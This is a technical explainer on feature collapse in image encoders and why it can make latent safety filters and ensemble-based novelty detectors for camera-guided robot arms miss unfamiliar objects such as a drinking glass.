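# Feature collapse: image encoders that map novel observations onto familiar latent states

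## How a latent safety filter judges whether a situation is new

An encoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a list of numbers. Feature collapse is a fault in which the encoder gives an unfamiliar image the same or nearly the same numbers as a familiar one. This matters in robotics because many robots that work from camera images now act only on the compressed version. A learned model uses it to predict the result of a proposed action, and a safety filter blocks the action if the predicted result looks like a failure.

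Engineers have long used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in safety filters to compute the states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure, whatever it does next. The method traditionally needs a list of the physical quantities that matter and equations for how they change. This is manageable for a car that must not hit an obstacle, but nearly impossible for a robot that must not spill sweets from an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore moved the whole calculation into the codes of a learned model and called the result a latent safety filter.

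### One image through the filter

In an invented example, a robot arm works at a table with a camera pointed at the tabletop. Its builders recorded it pushing, lifting and stacking wooden blocks, and sometimes knocking a stack over, and they trained every network in the system on those recordings. The blocks resemble a simulated task by Nakamura and colleagues, in which an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. One day somebody leaves a drinking glass where a block would usually stand.

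The encoder E turns the camera's observation o into a latent state z, or code. In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, z has 544 numbers, while a single colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. For their real robot, they used a ready-made image encoder, DINOv2, and z was much longer, with 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers. In both cases, the later steps use only z, not o.

The arm's ordinary controller, the task policy, now proposes an action a, for instance closing the gripper with a certain force. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets out the machinery in three parts:

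- Encoder: z = E(o)
- Latent dynamics: ẑ′ ~ f(z, a)
- Failure classifier: ℓ(z)

The dynamics model f predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The prime marks the next time step, and the hat marks a code that f predicted rather than one the encoder computed from an image. The sign ~ means "drawn from", because f may give a spread of possible outcomes. E and f together form a latent world model.

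The classifier ℓ gives a code a positive score for safe and a negative score for failed. Nakamura and colleagues trained it on observations labelled safe or unsafe. The loss penalises a safe observation that scores below a small positive margin, and a failed one that scores above the negative of that margin. Without the margin, a network that scored everything zero would incur no penalty.

A classifier of this kind recognises a failure only once it has happened, which is too late for a filter. The filter therefore uses a second score, the safety value V:

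V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′) }

The value of a code is the lower of two numbers: its score now, and the value of the next code if the robot takes the best action open to it. Suppose a leaning stack still scores ℓ = 0.6, but even the best action leads to a code with value −0.2. Then V is −0.2. The stack is standing, and it is already lost. Nakamura and colleagues show the difference on a recorded sequence in which their simulated arm pushes the red blocks too hard. The classifier marks only the last frame, step 28, where the blocks have fallen over. V is already negative at step 14, when they begin to tip. (In practice the equation also contains a discount factor, which makes the learning converge to a single solution.)

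If V(ẑ′) is above a threshold δ, the robot executes the proposed action; otherwise it follows a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V. In theory δ could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for numerical error and delay. Some latent filters don't learn a V and instead test a fixed backup plan against the latent dynamics while the robot runs, but they also depend on E and f.

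The design does help on familiar scenes. In 50 simulated trials with blocks in random starting positions, the unfiltered policy toppled a red block in 36% of trials and the filtered one in 20%, while the share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. A 20% failure rate is still high for scenes like those the system had trained on.

### Predicting first, then looking

Much of the work on latent filters uses a type of world model called the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and the Dreamer series of learning agents made it standard. The model carries a code z and a memory h from one time step to the next. It draws z at random from a predicted distribution and computes h without any randomness. Hafner and colleagues found that the model needed both, because it has trouble retaining information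 for long without h and cannot represent several possible futures without z.

Each time step then has two parts, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe for the second version of Dreamer:

1. The model predicts the code from the memory of past codes and actions, without the new image. This prediction is the prior, ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
2. The new image comes in, and the encoder computes a code from the image and the memory together. This is the posterior, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).

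When the arm pushes a block, the prior might place the block two centimetres further along. If the block stuck to the table, the image shows this and the posterior corrects the code. The notation z = E(o) is shorthand, since the encoder also takes the memory as input. Training pulls the prior and posterior towards each other with unequal strength. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, in which the term that moves the prior towards the posterior has weight 1 and the term that makes the posterior easier to predict has weight 0.1.

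An imagined rollout is a chain of codes predicted using only the prior. The second Dreamer starts each rollout from a posterior code, computed from a real image, and then runs the prior forward for 15 steps with no further images. Nakamura and colleagues learn V the same way. In their experiment with a simulated car, each rollout starts from the code of a randomly chosen recorded observation and lasts 25 steps. A real image therefore enters the rollout only at the start, through the encoder. If the starting code is wrong, nothing later in the rollout can correct it. A running robot does receive a new image at the next time step, but that image passes through the same encoder.

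### Novelty, ignorance and chance

An observation is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For the arm, another wooden block is in-distribution and the glass is OOD. An action can also make a familiar scene OOD, for example if the arm swings at a block far harder than it ever did in the recordings. Novelty is not always dangerous. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues still worked when they gave the real robot a bag of sweets in a new colour or changed the background. Ideally, a filter would detect the kind of novelty that makes the model's predictions unreliable.

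Whether a situation is new is a question of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world itself. If the arm lets go of a block balanced on an edge, the block may fall to the left or to the right, and a thousand more recordings will not make the outcome predictable. How a glass behaves in the gripper is uncertain because the recordings contain no glass, and a few hundred recordings of glasses would largely remove that uncertainty. A filter that confused the two kinds of uncertainty would refuse actions with familiar objects merely because their outcomes vary.

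The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several dynamics models and compare their predictions. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used this method to reward a learning agent for visiting places where its models' predictions differed, so that it would collect data there. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) applied it to latent world models in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and action. The networks start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Training makes their predictions similar on inputs like the training data, but it doesn't force them to match on other inputs, where they tend to differ.

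Ensemble disagreement is the variance of those answers. With K models, where μₖ is the prediction of model k and μ̄ is the average of all K predictions,

D(z, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

For a push against a wooden block, three models might predict a single number of the code as 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. The average is 0.50, the squared deviations add up to 0.0008, and dividing by K − 1 = 2 gives D = 0.0004. For a code unlike any in the training data, they might predict 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95. The average is 0.55, the squared deviations add up to 0.285, and D is 0.1425, about 350 times as large. A real code has many numbers, and the simplest way to extend D is to average the variance over all of them. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving with the third version of Dreamer, does this over 32 × 32 = 1,024 dimensions.

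With enough data, chance alone should not raise D. If the balanced block falls left half the time (call it −1) and right half the time (+1), a model that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average, 0. All three models end up near 0, so D is close to zero even though each model is wrong on every trial. Sekar and colleagues rely on this argument, but it assumes plenty of data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) object that the plain variance mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Each of their models predicts a spread as well as an average. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they subtract the spread that the individual models predict from the spread of the whole ensemble. This measure is more careful than the variance, but it is computed from the same inputs, z and a.

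### Failures that the model cannot predict

Without such a signal, a filter can avoid only the failures its world model can predict. V is computed from imagined rollouts, and a rollout lowers V only if it reaches a code that ℓ scores as a failure. The arm's recordings include toppled blocks, so rollouts can end in toppled blocks, but the recordings include no broken glass. The dynamics model therefore has no examples from which to predict a glass cracking in the gripper, and the classifier was never trained on images labeled as shards. As a result, a grip that is harmless on wood may well get a high V on glass.

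Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that must keep out of two regions, one round and one rectangular. The car never enters the rectangle in the training data. When the researchers had the world model predict the outcome of a sequence of actions that steers the car into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped from there to somewhere safe in a single step. A value function that learns from such rollouts gets no signal that the rectangle, or the approach to it, is dangerous. Cao and Bansal (2026) describe the same mechanism in general terms in *When World Models Lie*. A model that predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions makes V too high, so the filter steps in late.

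Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of their filter on a car that had only ever driven straight or turned left. It judged a state unsafe whenever the car would have needed a right turn to escape, although the real car could have made that turn. V alone does not show whether missing data has made the filter too cautious or not cautious enough, or whether any data is missing at all. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly solved V would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

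A novelty signal is meant to cover this gap. If D(z, a) exceeds some limit, the filter can treat the predicted step as a failure for that reason alone and restrict the arm to actions whose outcomes the model has some basis for predicting. The filter of Seo and colleagues does this with its own uncertainty measure. With the glass on the table, the three dynamics models would ideally give different predictions, making D large, and the filter would keep the arm away.

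That hope depends on whether the features relevant to safety can be recovered from the code z, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* names as a central assumption of the approach. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that when two states of the world have the same code, a filter that uses only the code and the action must treat any given action the same way in both. They distinguish cases where the camera produces identical images of the two states, which no encoder could tell apart, from cases where the images differ but the encoder discards the difference.

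Pictures of a drinking glass and a wooden block differ, so the glass could only be confused with a block in the second way. Suppose the encoder gives the glass the same code as a block that the arm has lifted hundreds of times. What values do V and D then take?

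## Why trained encoders merge new inputs with familiar ones

If the encoder gives the glass and the block the same code, V and D each have the same value for both. This confusion is an unintended by-product of ordinary training, and researchers studying image classifiers were the first to name it.

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues built a classifier that measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the typical vector of each known class. An image far from every class counts as unfamiliar. The method fails if an unfamiliar image has a feature vector close to the typical vector of a known class, an effect they called feature collapse.

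More exactly, an encoder E collapses a new observation o* if o* is out-of-distribution and there is some in-distribution observation o for which

‖E(o*) − E(o)‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for distance, and ε is a distance too small to affect the later networks. If ε is zero, nothing computed from the code can distinguish the two observations. If ε is small but not zero, a sensitive enough detector could distinguish them in principle, but ordinary variation between wooden blocks would usually obscure the difference.

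Standard testing does not reveal the fault, because the held-out test set comes from the same recordings as the training set and so contains no glasses. An encoder that merges glasses with blocks scores as well on it as one that doesn't. For this reason, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, warns against comparing uncertainty methods by their likelihood on test data.

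### Other kinds of collapse

Machine learning has several faults with similar names.

| Term | Inputs concerned | What happens to their codes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collapse | Inputs unlike the training data | They coincide, or nearly coincide, with codes of familiar inputs |
| Representation collapse | All inputs | They all become one constant code |
| Posterior collapse | All inputs to a variational autoencoder | The encoder outputs the same distribution over codes for every input |
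| Neural collapse | Training inputs of a classifier | The codes of each class converge on the average of that class |

World models that learn by predicting the next code instead of the next image can suffer representation collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that an encoder trained jointly with the dynamics model can make the prediction task trivial by giving every observation the same code. The resulting model is useless for anything else, so its builders soon notice the collapse. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one defence, a loss term that spreads the codes into a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

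That defence does little against feature collapse. The cloud consists of the codes of training images, and a glass whose code falls in the middle of it doesn't change its shape. Even among familiar states, the defence offers limited protection. *ATLAS* (2026) points out that two latent spaces can have equally well-behaved overall distributions and still preserve quite different relationships between states. Good predictions don't rule out collapse either, because collapsed codes can be very easy to predict. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) calls a world model faithful only if it meets two separate conditions: its predicted codes match the codes of what really happens, and distinct states have distinct codes.

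Posterior collapse is a failure of variational autoencoders. The encoder in these networks outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training penalizes it for departing from a fixed distribution, the prior. If the penalty outweighs the benefit of describing the image, the encoder outputs the prior for every image. Dreamer-style world models have a similar penalty, which can cause a milder form of the same effect.

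Neural collapse is the phenomenon most closely related to feature collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers that were trained further after their training error had reached zero. The variation within each class becomes negligible, so the codes of all cat images, for example, converge towards their average. This finding covers only familiar images, but it shows that the network has learned to discard nearly all the differences between one cat and another. An unfamiliar animal that differs from a cat mostly in those ways would also be encoded near the cat average.

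In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) give the example of a network trained on dogs and cats that labels a mouse as a cat. The mouse's features are still far from the cat's in the earlier layers, but the difference has collapsed by the last layer before the output. They distinguish feature collapse from neural collapse but use neural collapse as a warning sign, flagging a layer when the variance within classes falls below 20% of the total variance.

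Neural collapse on the training set is an imperfect sign that an encoder will merge new inputs with familiar ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network can show neural collapse on its training images without showing it on test images of the same classes. If the features of a new cat image can differ from the average for cats, the features of a mouse, which the network was not trained on, may differ from it too. The paper also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance when the features were reused for another task. This would be expected if training had removed information that the other task needed.

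### A two-number example

The simplest route to collapse takes only a few lines of algebra. Let each "image" consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the training data x₁ varies between −2 and 2, with an average square of 1, and x₂ is always 0. For the robot arm, x₁ might be the position of the object on the table and x₂ its transparency, since every recorded object was an opaque block. The encoder is

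z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training adjusts w₁ and w₂ so that z predicts the target, x₁. The loss is the average of ½(z − x₁)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight:

- for w₁: the average of (z − x₁) · x₁
- for w₂: the average of (z − x₁) · x₂

Every training example has x₂ = 0, so the gradient for w₂ is zero however large the prediction error. The training data therefore never move w₂ from its random starting value.

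Most training procedures also use weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and a step size η, the update for w₂ is

w₂ ← (1 − ηλ) w₂

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step multiplies w₂ by 0.999. If w₂ starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.29 after 1,000 steps and 0.005 after 5,000. The same decay applies to the other weight, but the gradient of the prediction error offsets it, so that weight settles at 1/(1 + λ) = 0.99.

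Suppose a transparent object appears at a familiar position, giving the input (1, 5). Its code is 0.99 + 5 × 0.005, or about 1.02, compared with 0.99 for the familiar input (1, 0). The second number is five units from any value in the training data, but it changes the code by only 0.025. With more training, this difference shrinks to zero.

Without weight decay, w₂ would stay at 0.8 and w₁ would reach 1. The input (1, 5) would then get the code 5, which is outside the familiar range of −2 to 2, so a detector could notice it. But (1, −2) would get the code −0.6, the same as a familiar object at position −0.6. A random leftover weight therefore makes some novel inputs detectable by chance, while others still look familiar. Because the code is a single number, the encoder also can't represent transparency separately from position.

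The example is a proof about a linear encoder with two weights. Real encoders have nonlinear layers, and the weights that would respond to transparency also respond to edges and highlights on familiar objects, so training does change them. The proof shows that nothing in the loss preserves a direction in which the training data do not vary. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that direction a large network preserves.

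### Losses that favour discarding information

In the two-number example, the training data give no information about the effect of x₂. If x₂ instead varies randomly in training and is unrelated to both x₁ and the target, the gradient for w₂ becomes w₂ times the average square of x₂, and gradient descent drives the weight to zero even without weight decay. The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues has a similar example for classification. Both inputs are random, but the label depends only on the sign of x₁, so the best possible classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats (1, 1000) like any other input with x₁ = 1, although 1,000 is hundreds of times larger than any value in the training data.

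Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) note in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* that the information in a network can only stay the same or decrease from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output from the previous one alone. Later layers therefore cannot recover what an earlier layer has discarded. The paper presents feature collapse as the downside of a classifier's useful ability to ignore what is irrelevant to its task. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier can do better on its training data by relying on a few accidental regularities, and may then discard a large part of the input. For example, if every block in the recordings happened to be painted, the encoder could identify the block as a painted patch on the table and discard its shape.

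The severity of feature collapse depends on the data. In the 2020 experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained their distance-based classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether its uncertainty score separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen novel image as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their classifier reached 0.861, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary classifier. Adding a penalty that kept the network sensitive to changes in its input raised the result to 0.927. On an easier pair of datasets, clothing and handwritten digits, the best setting of the same penalty raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955. They suspect that collapse was worse on CIFAR-10 because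 its photographs vary so much within each class, so training more strongly favors mapping different images to similar features, but they did not test this explanation separately.

A latent safety filter is trained with similar losses. The world model of Seo and colleagues trains all its components jointly, and one of the targets is a failure margin, which measures how close a scene is to failure. A glass standing on the table is no closer to failure than a standing block, so this part of the loss does not train the encoder to separate them. A reward-prediction loss likewise does not train the encoder to separate two objects that earn the same reward. This follows from the form of the loss, not from measurements on a filter.

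Models that predict codes rather than images discard information by design. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because the encoder keeps only the features needed to predict one step ahead instead of using capacity on detail that doesn't affect any decision. *MotionJEPA* (2026) observed this loss during training. Its experiments used three simulated games whose true state consists of six or eight numbers, and codes of 192 numbers, so the codes had ample room for the whole state. At successive stages of training, the experiments used small models called probes to read each part of the state from the code. Some information that the probes could read at the start was unreadable later, so training had suppressed it.

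*MotionJEPA* also calls this feature collapse, though it concerns familiar scenes. It is still relevant to novel inputs, because if training can remove the position of an object that appears in every recording, there is little reason to expect it to keep a property that appears in none. However, a probe can fail even when the code contains the information, if it is encoded in a tangled form that a more flexible network might still be able to use.

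### The deep kernel learning objective

For one family of models, the tendency to merge inputs can be derived from the training objective. A Gaussian process predicts a target from the similarity between an input and the training examples, and it becomes more uncertain as that similarity falls. Similarity between raw images means little, so deep kernel learning first passes the images through a neural network f and compares the resulting features. The kernel function assigns a similarity of 1 to identical features and close to 0 to distant ones. The matrix K holds the similarities between all pairs of the N training inputs.

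Training maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed targets y. Apart from a constant,

log p(y) = −½ log|σ²K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(σ²K + s²I)⁻¹y

where σ² is the scale of the function, s² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Training learns σ², s² and the network f together. The first part is the complexity penalty and the second is the data fit. The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues builds on an argument by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, which runs as follows:

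1. Take σ² out as a factor by writing A = K + (s²/σ²)I. The complexity part becomes −(N/2) log σ² − ½ log|A|, and the data fit becomes −yᵀA⁻¹y / (2σ²).
2. At the best value of σ² the derivative is zero, which gives σ² = yᵀA⁻¹y / N. Substituting this makes the data fit equal to −N/2, whatever the features are.
3. The network can then raise the likelihood only through the complexity part. If it gives two training inputs the same features, two rows of K are equal and the determinant of K is zero. With the noise close to zero, |A| is close to zero as well, and −½ log|A| grows without limit.

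A standard Gaussian process cannot do this because its data points are fixed, but in deep kernel learning the network can move them. The network's limited capacity keeps the likelihood finite in practice, but van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that the objective encourages collapse unless something constrains f.

Not everyone accepts the premise. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) is a reply to Ober and colleagues on the claim that the determinant dominates once the data fit is constant. A calculation with two training points shows what the claim leaves out. The best σ² depends on A, and so on the features, which means that the targets still have an influence through the term −(N/2) log σ². With no noise, the sum of the two remaining terms is:

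| Targets of the two points | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.55 | 2.65 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.55 | −2.65 |

Pulling the points together raises the likelihood if their targets match and lowers it if they don't. The objective therefore favours merging only inputs with the same target, as does a classification loss.

The proof also covers only training points. A network that flattens the differences among training examples will probably flatten similar differences in new ones, but this is an inference. Two experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues support it. In one, they trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

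Another comparison used deep kernel models with constrained and unconstrained feature extractors on the CIFAR-10 and house-number test. One unconstrained model had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar images correctly. With a constrained extractor, the AUROC was 0.959. In a second pair of models, the AUROC was 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. Some of the gain may be due to architecture, because the constrained and unconstrained versions used different networks.

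None of the latent filters described so far ends in a Gaussian process, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Still, a network can be highly accurate on familiar images and completely unable to detect novel ones.

### Why a decoder does not prevent it

Many world models include a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the code. The decoder cannot rebuild both a glass and a block from a code that has lost the difference between them. However, this failure does not occur during training, because the decoder trains on the same recordings as the encoder, and none of them contains a glass.

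Suppose the two-number example also has a decoder that must recover both x₁ and x₂ from z. The decoder learns to scale z back to x₁ and to output 0 for x₂, which is correct for every training input. The gradient for w₂ is still zero, because w₂ affects the code only when x₂ is not 0. Given the new input (1, 5), the system returns (1, 0). A world model can similarly redraw an unfamiliar maze with the wrong walls.

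Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the safeguard. They took two methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass through a network, added a decoder, and included the squared reconstruction error in the loss with an adjustable weight. Their simplest test used two Gaussian clusters of points in a plane, centred at the same height, so that only the horizontal coordinate distinguished the classes. The encoder still collapsed the plane to one dimension, discarding the height. This is stronger evidence than the algebra above, because the clusters also spread vertically and keeping the height would have reduced the reconstruction error.

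Putting a larger weight on reconstruction helped only a little with real images. On handwritten digits, it improved detection of novel images for one of the two methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, it brought no improvement, and the reconstructed images in a related test lacked much of the originals' detail.

The 2020 paper by Postels and colleagues had reported the opposite. They also added a reconstruction error to the training loss, and novelty detection improved, though the uncertainty estimates became harder to interpret for inputs close to the training data. A difference in design may explain part of the disagreement, though neither paper tests this. Postels and colleagues attached the decoder to the layer whose codes they used to estimate uncertainty. In the image experiments of Charpentier and colleagues, the decoder read the output of the last residual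 block, before the pooling layer that condenses it. Information could therefore be available to the decoder but lost before it reached the part of the network that computes uncertainty.

In both studies, the main task was classification or regression, with reconstruction added. In a Dreamer-type world model, reconstruction is a main source of the training signal and the decoder works from the latent state, so the encoder probably retains more than a classifier would. It still retains only what helps to rebuild the recordings. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) makes a similar argument about the third version of Dreamer: an autoencoder's latent space keeps only the minimum needed to rebuild its training data, so reconstructions deteriorate quickly on anything else. The paper uses this deterioration to detect anomalies. Likewise,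 in the two-number example, the code of (1, 5) looks normal, but the rebuilt (1, 0) differs from the original input by 5.

### When the prediction outweighs the image

Dreamer-type world models have two further features that could produce collapse. The arguments for both are based on the architecture, and the experiments above do not test either.

One explanation concerns how the model combines its prediction, the prior, with the new image to form the posterior. The exact posterior follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each code by the probability of the image given that code. The model is too complicated for a formula to give the exact posterior, so the encoder learns to approximate it.

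Suppose the arm's model has only two codes, "block" and "empty table", and its memory makes the block 95% likely. If somebody has removed the block, the image is perhaps 10,000 times as probable under "empty table". Bayes' rule then gives "empty table" a probability of 99.8%, so an unexpected image overrides the prediction when it fits a familiar code. If a glass has replaced the block, the image fits neither code well. If it fits "empty table" three times as well as "block", because the table is visible through the glass, the probability of "block" falls only from 95% to 86%. An image that no code explains well provides little evidence against the model's prediction, even when the calculation is exact.

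The training loss adds to this because it includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which pulls the posterior towards the prior and so penalises unexpected codes. A posterior that puts all its probability on "empty table" has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, compared with ln(1/0.95), about 0.05, for one that puts it all on "block". At the third Dreamer's weight of 0.1, choosing "empty table" adds about 0.3 to the loss. The encoder learns to depart this far from the prior only in response to image features for which doing so reduced the rest of the loss by at least as much in the recordings. The recordings did not train it to do this for a rim and a highlight on a transparent surface.

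The strength of this effect in a real model is unknown. The weight of 0.1 is small, and the loss applies only during training, so it affects a running robot only through what the encoder has learned. A trained network can also respond to a strange image in ways that Bayes' rule would not predict, and may assign it a code far from any familiar one.

The form of the code also forces the encoder to merge inputs. Recent Dreamer models often use 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Sampling a class for every variable gives one of 32³² possible codes, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, or 160 bits of information. A 128 by 128 pixel colour image with the usual 8 bits per value has 393,216 bits. If a lamp brightens smoothly, the images form a continuum, but the number of codes is finite, so infinitely many images must have the same code.

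Counting shows that some images must share a code, but not that the glass must share one with a familiar image. A robot's recordings might contain a million images, which can occupy only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁸ codes. That leaves plenty of unused codes for the glass, and the forced mergers could all be between images that nobody could tell apart. Whether the glass gets one of the unused codes depends on training, as explained above.

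A larger code therefore does not prevent collapse by itself. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argued in 2021 that a narrow code of 25 numbers raised the risk of collapse in an earlier deep kernel model, and their own model uses 640. But Charpentier and colleagues found that while longer codes generally helped prediction on both familiar and shifted data, very long ones could make training numerically unstable and novelty detection worse. The models in *MotionJEPA* lost state information even though their codes had 192 numbers to represent a state of six or eight numbers.

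### Differences that an encoder should discard

An encoder that kept every difference would be of little use. The arm has to recognise a block in morning light and lamplight, whichever way its grain runs. It can apply what it learned about one block to another only if their codes are similar. Nakamura and colleagues' filter coped with a bag of sweets in a new colour, which may well be because its encoder gave colour little weight.

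When Charpentier and colleagues trained on grey handwritten digits and tested on coloured ones, forcing the encoder to represent colour lowered accuracy on the coloured digits, because the later layers had never learned that colour is irrelevant to which digit it is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also point out that ignoring new information can be correct, using their input of (1, 1000). A classifier should flag the value of 1,000 if it is a medical measurement, but is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

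Merging two inputs is dangerous when the discarded difference changes what happens next, and harmless otherwise. Control theory formalises this idea as bisimulation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* defines two states as behaviourally indistinguishable if they give equal rewards and equivalent transitions under every action. A red block and a blue block of the same weight meet this condition, so an encoder can merge them without loss. A block and a drinking glass meet it for most actions, such as leaving them alone or pushing them slowly, but not for a firm grip.

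However, applying the test requires knowing what a firm grip does to a glass, and the recordings don't show that. The transparency of the glass and the new colour of the sweet bag are both properties that never varied in the training data, so no loss computed on those data can determine which of them the encoder will need.

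## Why an ensemble behind a shared encoder cannot see the merger

The ensembles described so far receive a code and a proposed action, but no image. Seo and colleagues, for instance, train one world model, freeze it and run their recordings through its encoder. The resulting codes and the recorded actions are the only training data for the five or ten small networks in their ensemble. All these networks therefore depend on the same encoder's compression of the image.

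For the glass on the table, the consequence follows in four steps:

1. The disagreement D(z, a) is a function of the code and the action.
2. The code comes from the shared encoder, z = E(o), so the disagreement for an image o is D(E(o), a).
3. If the encoder has merged the image o* of the glass with an image o of a block, then E(o*) = E(o).
4. Therefore D(E(o*), a) = D(E(o), a) for every action a.

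None of these steps depends on K, the number of members. The arm has lifted the block hundreds of times, so the members make nearly the same prediction for it, which makes D low for the block and exactly as low for the glass.

In a recurrent model, the ensemble also receives the memory h. Since h depends on past codes and actions, it is the same for two images if the past actions match and the encoder merged the earlier images. If the encoder samples its codes, two images merge when they produce the same distribution of codes. Their disagreement scores then have the same distribution.

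In the two-number encoder, once training has shrunk the weight on transparency to zero, the familiar input (1, 0) and the new input (1, 5) both have the code 0.99. Suppose three prediction heads estimate the object's position by multiplying the code by 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. For both inputs, they give 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding more heads would not distinguish the inputs, because each head would still give the same answer for both.

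### Codes that nearly coincide

Real encoders rarely give two different images exactly the same code. If the codes are merely close, the result depends on how sharply D responds to changes in z. Suppose D is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving the code by a distance d changes D by at most L · d. Then

|D(E(o*), a) − D(E(o), a)| ≤ L · ‖E(o*) − E(o)‖ ≤ Lε

where ε is the largest distance between the two codes. If the familiar image scores below the alarm threshold by a margin γ, the new image cannot set off the alarm as long as Lε ≤ γ.

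After 5,000 training steps, the codes of (1, 0) and (1, 5) still differed by about 0.025. The standard deviation of the three heads is about 0.01 times the size of the code, so L is about 0.01. The extra transparency can therefore raise the disagreement by at most 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025. A block slightly further along the table causes the same rise, and a block at position 2 causes a disagreement of 0.02, twice that of the transparent object.

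For a large network, L may be enormous. The bound then allows an ensemble's output to change greatly in response to a tiny difference between codes, though nothing in its training makes it do so.

### A limit for any detector that reads the code

The Lipschitz bound applies to one pair of images and one score, but a more general result applies to every detector whose only input is z.

Let P be the distribution of codes from familiar observations and Q the distribution of codes from novel ones. A detector raises the alarm on some set B of codes. Its false-alarm rate is P(B), the probability that a familiar code falls in B, and its detection rate is Q(B). The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

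TV(P, Q) = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)|

The detector's own set B is one of the sets in this comparison, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(B) − P(B) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This completes the proof for deterministic detectors, which always give the same answer for the same code. A randomized detector raises the alarm on code z with some probability φ(z). If p and q are the densities of P and Q, the difference between its two rates is the integral of φ(z)(q(z) − p(z)). That integral is largest when φ is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else. This is a deterministic detector, so randomizing cannot increase the difference. The inequality is standard in hypothesis testing, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software for distinguishing machine-written essays from human ones.

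If P and Q coincide, the total variation distance is zero and the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, so the detector does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. This holds even if the images themselves look quite different. *Learning to Test* (2026), which tests for instability in latent space, notes that an encoder can discard aspects of its input that don't affect stability, and that inputs may then change in those respects without changing the distribution of codes. That loss is harmless for the method by assumption, but not for a robot arm about to grip a glass.

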